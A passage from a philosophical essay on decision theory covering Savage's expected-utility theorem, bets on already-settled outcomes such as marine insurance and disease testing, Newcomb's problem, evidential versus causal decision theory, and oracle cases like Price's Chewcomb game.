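With these numbers, the cook should use the bowl if p is below 4%, the saucer if p is between 4% and 80%, and the bin if p is above 80%. The egg is already good or rotten, and no action is best in both cases. A cook who ignored everything that depended on the state of the egg would have no way to choose.

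Savage derives the rule that the cook should multiply and add from conditions that a consistent person's preferences should meet. One condition is that she can rank all the available actions without the ranking going in a circle. Another comes from what Savage calls the sure-thing principle. If a businessman would buy a property knowing that the Republicans will win the next election, and would also buy it knowing that the Democrats will, he should buy it without waiting to find out who wins. More generally, a choice between two actions should depend only on the circumstances in which their results differ.

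Probability comes into the theory through bets. Savage imagines a person who has a brown egg and a white egg and wins $1 if the one she names turns out to be good. She can exchange both eggs for fresh ones whatever happens, so the $1 is her only reason to care which is good. If she names the brown egg, it is more probable to her that the brown egg is good than that the white one is.

Comparisons with coin tosses can then turn this ranking into numbers. Suppose she considers the 32 possible sequences of heads and tails in five tosses equally likely. If she would rather bet that an egg is rotten than that one particular sequence occurs, but would rather bet that one of two given sequences occurs than that the egg is rotten, her probability that the egg is rotten lies between 1/32 and 2/32. Longer sequences give narrower limits. The tosses can be past or future, as long as she doesn't know the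 results.

The result is a representation theorem. As Joyce (2009) explains in *Savage's Theory*, anyone whose preferences meet the conditions ranks actions by their expected utility. The conditions do not involve chance processes, repetition or when an outcome is settled. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) have since derived Savage's theorem from a more general one.

The theorem creates a problem for someone who prefers bets on unsettled outcomes to bets on settled ones. Suppose she would rather bet on tomorrow's coin toss than on yesterday's, whichever side she has to back. For her preferences to fit Savage's theory, heads and tails would both have to be more probable for tomorrow's toss than for yesterday's. This is impossible, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 for each toss. Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiments suggest that people sometimes choose in a similar way, but no assignment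 of probabilities makes such choices maximise expected utility.

Savage acknowledged that his theory, like logic, can reveal an inconsistency but not how to remove it. Someone who assigns expected values to bets on tomorrow's coin toss but not on yesterday's could become consistent by assigning them to neither. She would then also have to give up expected value for dice, where the restriction was meant to preserve it.

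### Losing $4.80 however the coin falls

Two trades show what the inconsistency can cost. Suppose a man follows rule (1) and cares only about money. Before a fair coin is tossed, he values a ticket that pays $10 on heads at $5, so he buys one for $4.90. The coin then lands under a cup. Because the outcome is now settled, he values the ticket at nothing and sells it back for $0.10, which leaves him $4.80 poorer than when he started.

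| | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| He keeps the ticket | +$5.10 | −$4.90 |
| He sells it back | −$4.80 | −$4.80 |

Selling leaves him 10 cents better off if the coin shows tails and $9.90 worse off if it shows heads. He has learned only that the coin has landed, and he knew when he bought the ticket that it would, so he has no new reason to think tails more likely. The ticket seller doesn't need to know how the coin landed either, and can repeat the trade as long as the man has money.

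A sensible man might foresee this and refuse to buy, but he would then be turning down a bet he considers excellent. Suppose the ticket is on sale for $1. Before the toss he values it at $5, yet he refuses it because he knows he will sell it for 10 cents as soon as the coin lands. He might even pay somebody $3 to lock the ticket away until the cup comes off, so that he can't sell it. He could instead buy the ticket and refuse to sell it, but then he would be letting a settled payoff count and would no longer be following the rule.

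Another reply is that losing money in a series of trades does not prove anyone irrational. People who buy a concert ticket and then stop liking the band may sell it at a loss simply because their tastes changed. Putnam resists a related argument about someone who cannot rank a religious life against a life of pleasure. She would prefer the life of pleasure with a beautiful lover to the same life with a plain one, but has no preference between either of these and the religious life. A decision theorist could therefore replace the beautiful lover with the religious life, then the religious life with the plain lover, and claim that she had no reason to complain at either step. Putnam answers that she does have a reason, because what matters most to her is making the choice herself.

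Both replies point to something the person cares about that the trades leave out. The man with the coin cares only about money. His ticket pays the same amount in the same circumstances before and after the toss, and his evidence about those circumstances has not changed. He loses money because he has put two different prices on the same thing. He could defend those prices by saying that he also enjoys the suspense of an open future and would pay $5 for it. That taste would be consistent, but other people need not share it, and it would not show that they are wrong to count settled payoffs.

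### Ships already lost and diseases already caught

Insurers have long sold cover against losses that may already have happened. Before radio, a ship could sink months before its owner heard the news, and merchants wanted to insure cargoes whose fate nobody on shore knew. The traditional policy form of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, therefore covered a ship "lost or not lost". Under a schedule to Britain's *Marine Insurance Act 1906*, which reproduces the form, this phrase means that the policy covers a loss even if it happened before the parties made the contract, unless the buyer knew of the loss and the insurer did not.

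The *Marine Insurance Act 1906* also protects the insurer. If the ship had already arrived safely when the parties made the contract, the insurer keeps the premium unless it knew of the arrival. The Act does void marine policies that are mere wagers, but the test is whether the buyer has a stake in the voyage, not whether the voyage is still in progress.

Suppose a merchant has £10,000 of cargo on an overdue ship and a credence of 1 in 20 that it has sunk. A full policy has an expected payout of £500, and she might reasonably pay £600 for it if losing the cargo would bankrupt her. Under rule (1), the payout counts if the ship is still at sea but not if it has already reached port or sunk. She does not know which is true, so she cannot apply the rule, just like the homeowner who did not know whether the world is deterministic.

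Testing for a disease is also a bet on a settled fact, like prescribing antibiotics before the lab results arrive. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% probability of carrying an infection that does 100 units of harm if untreated. A cure always works, but its side effects do 5 units of harm, and a test that is never wrong does 1 unit of harm. Treating nobody causes an expected 10,000 units of harm, and treating everybody causes 5,000. Testing everybody and treating only the infected causes an expected 1,000 + (100 × 5) = 1,500.

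A patient following rule (1) would ignore both the harm of the infection and the benefit of the cure, because both depend on whether she already has it. She would count only the harm done by the test and the treatment, so she would refuse both. If all 1,000 people reasoned this way, about 100 infected people would go untreated. These 1,000 cases are the kind of long run the restriction's defender asked for, even though whether each person is infected is already settled.

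Rule (1) therefore fails as a general rule for decisions. The real danger in such bets is that the other party may already know the outcome. Marine insurance law addresses this with rules about what each party knew when they signed, and otherwise treats the bet as valid.

### Letting a coin choose the ticket

Rule (2), which ignores payoffs that no chance process produced, avoids most of these objections. If ordinary tosses, shipwrecks and infections involve chance, the rule allows bets on them before or after the event. It is distinctive in ignoring the payoffs of bets on facts like the digits of pi.

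Suppose a woman has a credence of one half that some remote digit of pi is odd. An "odd" ticket pays $10 if the digit is odd, and an "even" ticket pays $10 if it is even. Under rule (2) she values both tickets at nothing. A seller offers to toss a fair coin and give her the odd ticket on heads and the even ticket on tails. Whatever the digit is, she has a one-half chance of receiving the winning ticket, so the $10 depends on a chance process and the offer is worth $5 to her. She pays $4.90, the coin lands heads, and she receives the odd ticket.

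If she considers the odd ticket worthless because only arithmetic remains to be discovered, she will sell it for 10 cents. She would have done the same with the even ticket, so she loses $4.80 whichever way the coin falls. If she still values the ticket at $5 because a coin chose it, she has to say that an identical ticket she picked herself would be worth nothing. Neither valuation makes much sense for someone who only wants the money.

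Savage's theorem helps less here than it did with eggs and coins. He listed the digits of pi among the things a person might be uncertain about, but called the example a little anomalous, because anyone could in principle work them out by thinking. His idealised person, like a reasoner who fitted Lewis's model exactly, would have no doubt about them. His derivation therefore does not show how ordinary people should bet on such questions, and it may not cover God's existence either, if God necessarily exists or necessarily does not.

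This gap is no reason to ignore the payoffs. A person who cannot calculate the digit still has to decide whether to buy the ticket and, as in the bet on 8,051, has good evidence to go on. It is much harder to say what evidence would support any particular probability for God's existence. But that problem is about evidence, so it falls under rule (4), and it would be just as serious if God's existence had somehow depended on a coin toss.

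## Newcomb's problem: the money is already in the box or it is not

In Newcomb's problem, a person's choice is strong evidence about what the closed box contains. The decision to bet gave no such evidence about the outcome in the earlier cases of ships, infections and digits of pi. A merchant's decision to insure her ship doesn't make her think it more likely to have sunk. Two ways of calculating expected value that give the same answer about the ship therefore give different answers about the boxes.

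### Two calculations

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two, and the chooser values every dollar equally. One approach weights each payoff by its probability given that she has made a particular choice:

One box: (0.99 × $1,000,000) + (0.01 × $0) = $990,000

Both boxes: (0.01 × $1,001,000) + (0.99 × $1,000) = $11,000

This is the method of evidential decision theory, which ranks options by the results one would expect on learning that one had chosen them. It would favour taking one box even if the predictor were much less accurate. If the predictor is right with probability R, taking one box has the higher expected value when 1,000,000R is greater than 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R), or when R is above 0.5005. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner worked out this figure and saw no puzzle.

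The other approach holds the contents of the closed box fixed. Let p be the chooser's credence that the million is there. One box is then worth $1,000,000p, and both boxes are worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so it is better by dominance. Causal decision theory, which ranks options by their expected effects, gives this answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the dependence relevant to the theory as "causal rather than merely evidential".

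The value of p can change while the chooser is deciding. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) points out that someone who decides to take both boxes should then expect the closed one to be empty. The figures below are for a 99% reliable predictor.

| The chooser's state of mind | Credence in the million | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has decided on one box | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
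| Undecided | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Has decided on both boxes | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Evidential decision theory compares the $990,000 in the top row with the $11,000 in the bottom row. Causal decision theory compares the two figures within each row, and taking both boxes has the higher figure in every row. A two-boxer can therefore admit that her decision is bad news. She expects to leave with about $1,000, and thinks she would have left with nothing if she had taken only the closed box.

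### Lewis's formula

Dominance gives an answer only when one option is better in every state. For other cases causal decision theory needs a formula, and the best-known one is by David Lewis:

U(A) = C(K₁)V(A and K₁) + C(K₂)V(A and K₂) + …

Here A is an option, and each K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the chooser cares about do and do not depend on what she does. C(K) is her credence in that hypothesis, and V(A and K) is the value of choosing A if the hypothesis is true. Newcomb's problem has two such hypotheses. If K₁ is true, the closed box is full, so she gets $1,000,000 by taking only that box and $1,001,000 by taking both. If K₂ is true, the closed box is empty, so she gets nothing by taking only that box and $1,000 by taking both.

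The formula uses the chooser's credence in K, not her credence in K given that she chooses A. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, quotes Lewis as calling this "essential". If the credences shifted with the act, K₁ would get a weight of 0.99 in the sum for taking one box and 0.01 in the sum for taking both. The totals would again be $990,000 and $11,000, and the formula would only restate evidential decision theory. Lewis kept the credences the same for every option because the chooser cannot affect which dependency hypothesis is true. Each hypothesis already includes everything her choice can affect.

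Plommer describes two game shows that illustrate this. In one, the host watches whether the contestant takes $10 from a transparent box, then hands her an envelope containing $100 if she left the $10 and nothing if she took it. She is confident that leaving the $10 would bring her $100 and taking it only $10, so by Lewis's formula she should leave it. In the other, the host has already put $100 or nothing in a closed box, based on a reliable prediction of what she will do, and she gets the closed box either way. By the same formula, she should now take the $10. The evidential calculation gives the same figures for both shows.

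Some of Gardner's readers thought this was correct. One wrote that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as a game in which the person moves first and in full view. Nozick replied that anyone who argues from a parallel case also has to explain why the original seems less clear. That explanation must not itself be a reason to decide the two cases differently. He applied the same standard to his own examples.

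### Changing one feature at a time

Two-boxers often say that the million is already in the box or it is not. This sounds like rule (1), which ignores payoffs that depend on settled facts. Changing the example shows whether their argument depends on timing.

Expected value worked for bets on coins that had already landed. Plommer gives another example, a choice between $10 and a closed box that holds $21 if a fair coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. The closed box is worth $10.50 under both evidential and causal decision theory, because choosing it gives no evidence about how the coin landed.

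Now suppose the million depends on a future event. Before the chooser decides, a predictor who never makes a mistake loads a lottery machine with 100 balls and locks it. He includes 99 winners if he predicts that she will take one box, but only one winner if he predicts that she will take both. She chooses today, and the machine draws a ball tomorrow. If the ball is a winner, the organisers put $1 million in the closed box before she opens it.

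The evidential calculation gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, as before. But the million is no longer settled, because a chance process will decide whether the chooser gets it. The argument for taking both boxes is still just as good, because she cannot add or remove a winning ball, and whichever ball comes out, she will have $1,000 more if she took both.

| How the million gets into the closed box | Settled at the time of choice? | Is the choice evidence about it? | Does the choice influence it? | Better option |
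|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's coin landed heads | yes | no | no | both boxes |
| Tomorrow's coin lands heads | no | no | no | both boxes |
| The predictor put it there yesterday | yes | yes | no | disputed |
| The predictor's machine draws a winner tomorrow | no | yes | no | disputed |
| The host puts it there after seeing one box taken | no | yes | yes | one box |

In the first four rows, the answer is the same whether or not the million is already settled. The theories disagree only where the choice is evidence about the million but has no influence on it. Two-boxers should therefore object that the evidential calculation ignores this lack of influence, which is the complaint behind rule (3), and they need not object that chance is missing.

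Rule (1) also recommends taking both boxes, but only because it treats the closed box as worthless. One of Gardner's readers suggested offering, before choosing, to sell a bystander the contents of whatever one takes for $10,000. Suppose instead that a woman has already taken both boxes and somebody offers to buy the closed one, unopened. Her credence that it contains the million is 0.01, so it is worth $10,000 to her. Under rule (1) she should sell it for $1, because its contents are settled.

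Under rule (3), the million counts when she is deciding whether to sell the closed box, because selling it would mean giving up whatever is inside. The million doesn't affect her choice between one box and two, because she gets the closed box either way. Rule (3) can therefore explain why she should take both boxes without requiring her to give one away.

### The inherited disease

Nozick used the man with the unknown father to reject a compromise in which a chooser applies dominance only if the states are probabilistically independent of the options, and otherwise uses the evidential calculation. The compromise would justify taking one box, since the contents of the closed box are not probabilistically independent of the choice. But it would also justify the man choosing baseball to avoid a hereditary disease.

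Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an early death would reduce the value of the man's life by 100 units, and that he would get 5 more units from an academic career than from baseball. His credence that he has the gene is 0.8 given that he becomes an academic and 0.2 given that he becomes a baseball player. The evidential calculation gives 5 − (0.8 × 100) = −75 for the academic career and −(0.2 × 100) = −20 for baseball. But if his credence that he has the gene is the same number q for both careers, the figures are 5 − 100q and −100q, and the academic career is better by 5 whatever q is.

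According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, tobacco companies promoted a similar story in the 1950s, suggesting that a genetic disposition causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, so smoking itself is harmless. They assumed that people who believed this would keep smoking. But under the evidential calculation, people who dread cancer should stop smoking even if they accept the story, because smoking would still be evidence that they have the disposition.

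Defenders of evidential decision theory reply with the "tickle defence". The man already knows that he is drawn to scholarship, and this inclination is evidence that he has the gene. Once he has taken it into account, his choice of career gives him no further evidence about the gene. If his credence in having the gene is now 0.8 whichever career he chooses, the evidential calculation also favours the academic career, by −75 to −80. By the same reasoning, a smoker who already feels the craving may light a cigarette.

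The defence works well for ordinary cases, but it makes them less useful as a guide to Newcomb's problem, where everybody wants the money and the choice is still evidence about what is in the box. Neal therefore changes the story about smoking. Everybody wants to smoke and knows that smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion that does cause cancer also affects which theory of decision people find convincing. People cannot tell from a craving whether they have the lesion, so a person's decision is evidence about whether she has it. Neal thinks she should still smoke. Ahmed, whose book on evidential decision theory Neal discusses, considers it absurd that a lesion could do this. If Neal is right that the case is possible, an evidential theorist who would smoke in the ordinary version has to explain how this one is different.

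### The Idle Argument

The argument for taking both boxes can sound like fatalism. It has almost the same form as the Idle Argument, an ancient argument for fatalism that Cicero discusses in *On Fate*. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you will not recover, whether or not you call one. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

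The argument applies dominance to two states, "I will recover" and "I will not recover", and calling a doctor is an expense in both. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, replied that the recovery and the doctor's visit may be fated together. In that case the patient would not recover without a doctor, so the outcome depends on what the patient does even if it was settled long ago.

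*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a modern version. A student reasons that whether she is going to pass an exam or fail it, she will have more fun if she doesn't study, so she shouldn't study. But her credence that she will pass is 0.9 if she studies and only 0.2 if she doesn't. Suppose passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, while failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is then (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is (0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × −2) = −0.6. So she should study, by both evidential and causal decision theory.

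Evidential theorists think the two-boxer makes the same mistake as the student, because both apply dominance to states that are not probabilistically independent of the options. Causal theorists reply that studying helps the student pass, but leaving the $1,000 behind does not help fill the closed box. Theorists of both kinds reject the Idle Argument, so believing that the future is settled does not commit anyone to taking both boxes.

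If fate has settled whether the patient will recover, rule (1) leads to the same conclusion as the Idle Argument. Under rule (3), her recovery counts if the doctor can help.

### Who ends up richer

The best-known argument for taking one box is that people who do so get rich. Philosophers call it the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the question a one-boxer might ask a two-boxer who claims to be the rational one. Suppose 1,000 people take one box, 1,000 take both, and the predictor is right about 990 people in each group.

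| | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 990 people win $1,000,000 | 10 people win nothing | $990,000 |
| Took both boxes | 10 people win $1,001,000 | 990 people win $1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers point to the last column. Two-boxers reply that among people with full boxes, those who took both won $1,000 more, and the same is true among people with empty boxes. One-boxers won more on average because nearly all of them had a full box in front of them. As *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains this reply, the predictor let the successful one-boxers choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and they took the smaller sum. Most two-boxers could choose only between $1,000 and nothing. On this view, the predictor rewarded the one-boxers in advance for giving up $1,000 each.

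An economist who wrote to Gardner made the same point by saying that one-boxers compare the average winnings of two groups of people, when they should compare what one person would get from each choice. Nozick agreed that this was the issue but did not think stating it resolved anything. The chooser doesn't know whether her box is full, and her best evidence is the record of people who made the choice she is about to make. She has to decide whether to compare herself with people who make the same choice or with people whose boxes have the same contents as hers.

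The two sides agree about what she should do before the predictor examines her. At that stage, becoming the sort of person who takes one box would influence the prediction. It would raise her expected payoff by up to $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000, and causal decision theory would recommend it. Several of Gardner's readers planned to settle on one box early and then take both at the last moment. Nozick thought they underestimated the predictor.

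Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, argues that one-boxers control more than causal decision theory recognises. He imagines meeting his mirror double in a perfectly symmetrical, deterministic universe. If he throws a stone and kills a bird, his double kills another bird at the same moment. He does not cause the second death, since his double throws that stone, but he can ensure it by throwing his own. Leslie calls this "quasi-causation" and considers it "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done".

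In his version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs a computer replica of the chooser, which decides first. The chooser has already faced the boxes 20,000 times, often choosing as randomly as possible, and the predictor has been right every time. If the chooser opens the transparent box now, his replica will already have opened its copy of that box, and the million will not be there. Lewis also thought of prediction in terms of replicas, but he would take the thousand however reliable the predictor was.

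Leslie thinks the dominance argument goes wrong by treating the two choices as disconnected. As a test, he replaces the replica with an actor who watches the chooser and tries to copy him, but sometimes fails. One can still draw up a table in which one option is better whatever the actor does, but relying on it would be foolish, because the actor will probably do whatever the chooser does. So a table alone cannot establish that dominance applies.

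Two-boxers can accept this because the chooser influences the actor, but they deny that the chooser influences a replica that has already finished. Leslie's idea of making something certain may also cover cases it should not. If the link between the gene and academic careers were perfect, a man who chose baseball could be certain that he lacked the gene, but his choice would not protect him. Leslie excludes this case by limiting quasi-causation to replicas, but he then needs to explain why a perfect link between replicas gives someone a reason to act when other perfect links do not.

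In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one. The rest had no settled view or gave another answer. Plommer writes that the dominance argument has convinced most decision theorists. Of the first 148 readers who tried to solve the problem for Gardner, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five recommended cheating, and four argued that no such predictor could exist.

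### How the predictor does it

In August 2026, Neal argued that the debate has lasted so long because people rarely ask how the predictor works. He describes an ordinary predictor who sorts people into groups by facts such as where they were born, how tall they are and whether they have studied philosophy. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% would take one box, and 20% belong to a group in which 55% would. By partly randomising the predictions for the larger group, the predictor can correctly predict 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. The evidential calculation then gives an expected value of $770,000 for taking one box and $231,000 for taking both, so the two theories still disagree.

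To collect the data, the predictor would have to convince an early set of participants that the predictions were already accurate. This would be expensive and dishonest, but would not require new technology. The participants must also not know too much about how the predictions are made. Neal discusses a story in which a predictor asks a philosophy student only whether she is one. If she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can work out before deciding that her closed box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence, so she should take both boxes according to either theory.

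Neal also describes an "impersonal" version with one prediction for everybody. The organisers find out what most people in a population would do. If most would take one box, every participant's closed box contains the million. Otherwise, every closed box is empty. A participant knows that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which choice it is. If she considers herself typical, taking one box makes her 80% confident that the million is there, and the evidential expected value is $800,000 for one box and $201,000 for both. The evidential argument therefore still applies, but nobody can support it by saying that one-boxers end up richer, because in any such population everyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more than anyone who takes one.

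Neal recommends taking both boxes when the predictor relies on groups. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their religion, reading, diet and ancestry. Any of these differences might affect how people choose and also help the predictor guess. Neal thinks a participant who knew exactly how her choice and the prediction were connected would see that she should take both boxes. Since this is true whatever the connections are, she should also take both when she doesn't know them.

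Ahmed rejects the last step in a passage that Neal quotes. He argues that someone who lacks this information faces a different problem from someone who has it, because her choice is still a sign of what is in the box. Anyone who assumes that this makes no practical difference is assuming that evidential decision theory is false. The reply is consistent, but it has a drawback. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a case in which the predictor threatens to show the chooser what is in the closed box unless she pays $100,000. Once she had seen the contents, evidential decision theory would recommend taking both boxes, and people who do that nearly always find the closed box empty. With a 99% reliable predictor, she expects $890,000 if she pays and takes one box, and $11,000 if she refuses and then takes both, so the theory recommends paying to avoid seeing the contents.

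Causal decision theory also has awkward cases. *Causal Decision Theory is false* presents one in which the theory recommends a bet that the chooser is certain to lose.

Neal gives a different answer for a predictor who is almost never wrong. He argues that accuracy of around 99.99% would require a detailed simulation of each participant's thoughts, which is far beyond present technology and may be impossible. If such a simulation were conscious, a participant could not tell whether she was the real person or the simulated one. If she is real, taking only one box costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, her decision to take one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real closed box. If she considers the two possibilities equally likely, the expected gain from taking one box rather than both is (0.5 × $1,000,000) − (0.5 × $1,000) = $499,500, so causal decision theory also recommends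 taking one box.

This result assumes that a good enough simulation of a mind would be conscious and that a simulated participant would care how much money the real one gets. If the simulation were not conscious, Neal would treat it like a prediction from groups and take both boxes. In both cases, the contents of the real participant's closed box are already settled. Neal's advice changes when the simulation is conscious because the participant might then be the simulation, whose choice decides what goes into the box.

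## Cases that pull chance, settledness and influence apart

In the lottery-machine version of Newcomb's problem, the chance of a winning ball was the best guide to tomorrow's draw. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) describes a game in which the player has a better guide than the chance. He calls it the "chancy Newcomb problem", or Chewcomb for short.

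### The Chewcomb game

God offers a player a free bet on a fair coin. She wins $100 if she correctly bets on heads and $50 if she correctly bets on tails, and a wrong bet costs her nothing. Satan then tells her, also truthfully, that although the coin is fair, it will land tails on about 99% of the future occasions when she bets on it. He knows this because he has a crystal ball, and he does not tamper with the coin.

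| Bet | Value by the chances | Value by Satan's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 × $100 = $50 | 0.01 × $100 = $1 |
| Tails | 0.5 × $50 = $25 | 0.99 × $50 = $49.50 |

If Satan is right, a player who always bets on tails will win about $4,950 in 100 games, and one who always bets on heads will win about $100.

Satan's report is inadmissible evidence in Lewis's sense, so the Principal Principle does not require the player to have a credence of one half. Lewis thought it would be an "obvious blunder" to keep a credence of one half after learning that a fair coin will land heads in 99 of its next 100 tosses. This suggests that the player should bet on tails.

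Price argues that Lewis's causal decision theory makes this hard to say once the player may also decline to bet. Satan's 99% then applies only if she bets, so it is a credence conditional on an act, which Lewis's formula excludes. Price concludes that the formula must use one half instead, which favours heads.

Lewis therefore has three possible answers, and Price objects to each. If Lewis recommends heads in both games, he ignores evidence that he said should count. If he recommends tails in both, he contradicts his formula when the player may decline. If he recommends tails when she has to bet and heads when she may decline, he is consistent with both the evidence and the formula, but then an option no sensible player would use, turning down free money, reverses her choice.

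Lewis's formula may still be able to favour tails. Suppose the player has a credence b that she will bet. Her overall credence in tails is then 0.99b + 0.5(1 − b), or 0.5 + 0.49b. The formula can use this number because it is the same whichever option she is evaluating, and it makes tails the better bet whenever b is above about 0.34. Since the bet is free, she should be almost certain that she will take it, so b should be well above that threshold. Price might reply that people have no such credences about a choice they are still making, since he accepts the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

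Lewis wrote that he had "no firm views" about cases of foreknowledge and thought them more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. Price finds this unsatisfactory because Newcomb's problem is extraordinary too, and a theory that doesn't cover one strange case is harder to trust in the other.

### Whether the coin is still fair

The philosopher Ned Hall would deny that the chances and the evidence disagree. He compares chance to an expert who is extremely good at judging what evidence shows. On this view, chance can never conflict with reasonable credence when both are conditional on the same evidence. The chance of tails, given what Satan said, is therefore not one half. Price says that in such cases the chances "are not what they seem".

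Bradley takes a similar view of an otherwise fair coin that somebody steers to land tails whenever they see you toss it. He thinks the chance of tails, given that you toss it, is not one half, because chances depend on the whole situation and not just on the coin. The comparison is imperfect, since this person makes the coin land tails and Satan only reports that it will. But Bradley takes the same view of the oracle in the story about the soldier's armour.

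Price extends Hall's idea from chance to causation. He proposes that an outcome depends causally on an act if an ideal adviser would tell the person deciding to treat the act as evidence about the outcome. He illustrates this by changing the game to resemble Newcomb's problem. A closed box will contain $1 million tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and a transparent box holds $1,000. Satan says the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take only the closed box and heads for 99% of people who take both.

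The evidential calculation again gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. If Hall is right, taking one box also raises the chance of tails, and raising the chance of something is normally a way of influencing it. Price concludes that causal decision theory, properly understood, recommends one box here. He says the same about the original Newcomb problem, where the choice would influence a prediction made yesterday. He allows that people may prefer a more ordinary concept of causation, but thinks they should then follow the evidence wherever it disagrees with causation in that sense.

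This seems to imply that a smoker could cause herself to lack a cancer gene by giving up cigarettes. Price avoids that result with the tickle defence. But his proposal weakens rule (3), the rule about influence, because if we define influence by what an ideal adviser would count as evidence, we can no longer use the rule to criticize someone for confusing influence with evidence.

### Causal decision theory with an oracle

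*Decision and Foreknowledge* (Gallow 2021) keeps both the fair coin and the ordinary concept of causation. In its example, a ticket costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and a reliable oracle has said it will land tails. A causal theorist who used the chances would expect a net gain of (0.5 × $100) − (0.5 × $50) = $25 whatever the oracle said, so she would buy a ticket she knew to be worthless.

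Gallow thinks the mistake is in how she imagines the alternatives. Suppose someone turns down a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. We naturally tell him, "If you had taken the bet, you would have won," even though the chance of heads was one half when he refused. We imagine the same result because taking the bet would not have affected it. Gallow's general principle is that whatever a choice does not affect stays the same under every option, even if chance has yet to decide it. The buyer should then weigh the two results by her credence in each. Since she is certain of tails, the ticket is worth −$50 to her.

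This principle recommends tails in the Chewcomb game where the player has to bet. In the version with boxes, it recommends taking both, because the coin will land the same way whatever she chooses. A causal theorist can therefore use Satan's information without supposing that the player controls the coin.

Gallow gives another example of why the distinction matters. One of two Christmas presents contains a toy and the other a lump of coal, and the oracle says that whichever one gets a reindeer sticker will contain the toy. Putting the sticker on your own present would be good news, so evidential decision theory recommends it. Now suppose your sister places the sticker instead. She wants you to have the toy, but would have to pay $90 to put the sticker on your present. If you could see the toy already inside, you would think she was wasting her money.

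The principle is less helpful when the choice decides whether there is a toss. In *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals*, Schwarz imagines a game in which the player may toss a fair coin, winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails. A time traveller has told her that every fair coin tossed today will land tails. If she tosses, she can expect to lose $1. If she doesn't, she can't infer from the report how her coin would have landed, and going by the chances, she has turned down a bet with an expected value of $0.50. Gallow accepts that causal decision theory's advice in cases like this can depend on what the player expects to do. He regards this as an old problem for the theory that also arises without oracles.

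Knowing an outcome in advance does not remove a person's influence over it either. Gallow describes a pauper who can spend his life savings on armour that would raise his chance of surviving a battle from 10% to 90%. An oracle tells him he will survive. The prophecy may be true because he buys the armour, so it does not show that he would survive if he saved the money. Chrysippus similarly thought a patient might be fated to recover by calling a doctor.

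Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, argues that a similar conflict can arise without a crystal ball, in feasible experiments on entangled particles, whose measured results are correlated even when the particles are far apart. Causal decision theory assumes that common causes explain any correlation between a choice and results beyond its influence. The physicist John Bell showed that some quantum correlations have no such explanation if influence cannot travel between the particles. Cavalcanti therefore argues that a causal theorist who gives any credence to certain accounts of what causes the results should bet against quantum mechanics in some games, however much evidence she has for its predictions. She could avoid this by accepting that the particles influence each other at a distance, so her bets depend on her theory of causes as well as on the observed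 frequencies.

The Chewcomb payoffs count under rules (1) and (2), because the coin is still to be tossed and the toss is a genuine chance process. But neither rule sets their weight. Someone who adopted the rules because she thought chances were the only proper weights would bet on heads and win about $1 a game. If she bets on tails instead, she is relying on evidence that the chance of one half leaves out, so she has little reason to refuse good evidence about a coin that has already landed. The case counts against using chance as the test of which payoffs matter. It fits rule (4), which concerns the evidence for the probability, and on Gallow's account it does not count against rule (3).

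### A bet on what yesterday required

In Chewcomb, the present did not fix how the coin would land. Arif Ahmed devised a bet for someone who believes that the past fixes everything, including her own choice. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment discusses a version in which she must either raise her arm or keep it down. Let P be the claim that the state of the universe at noon yesterday and the laws of nature together guarantee that she keeps it down. The payoffs are as follows.

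| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | +$1 | −$10 |

She is certain that the world is deterministic. If she raises her arm, P must be false and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, P must be true and she wins $1. A bookmaker who shared her certainty could settle the bet by looking at her arm. Ahmed and Kment both think she should obviously keep it down.

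Under the usual form of causal decision theory, she should raise her arm. She cannot affect yesterday or the laws of nature, so her credence in P, call it p, is the same for both options. Raising her arm is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 dollars, and keeping it down is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10 dollars. Raising it is therefore worth $9 more whatever p is, although she knows she will lose $1 if she does.

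The $9 comes from comparing results that cannot both happen. If P is true, she wins $10 only by raising her arm when the past and the laws guarantee that she won't. People usually imagine this as Lewis did, by keeping the past as it was and supposing a "small miracle", a slight violation of the actual laws just before the act. That may be harmless when someone wonders what would have happened if she had caught an earlier train, but here the prize depends on the miracle. Keeping the laws and imagining a slightly different past doesn't solve the problem, because a matching bet about the laws, which Kment constructs, causes the same trouble.

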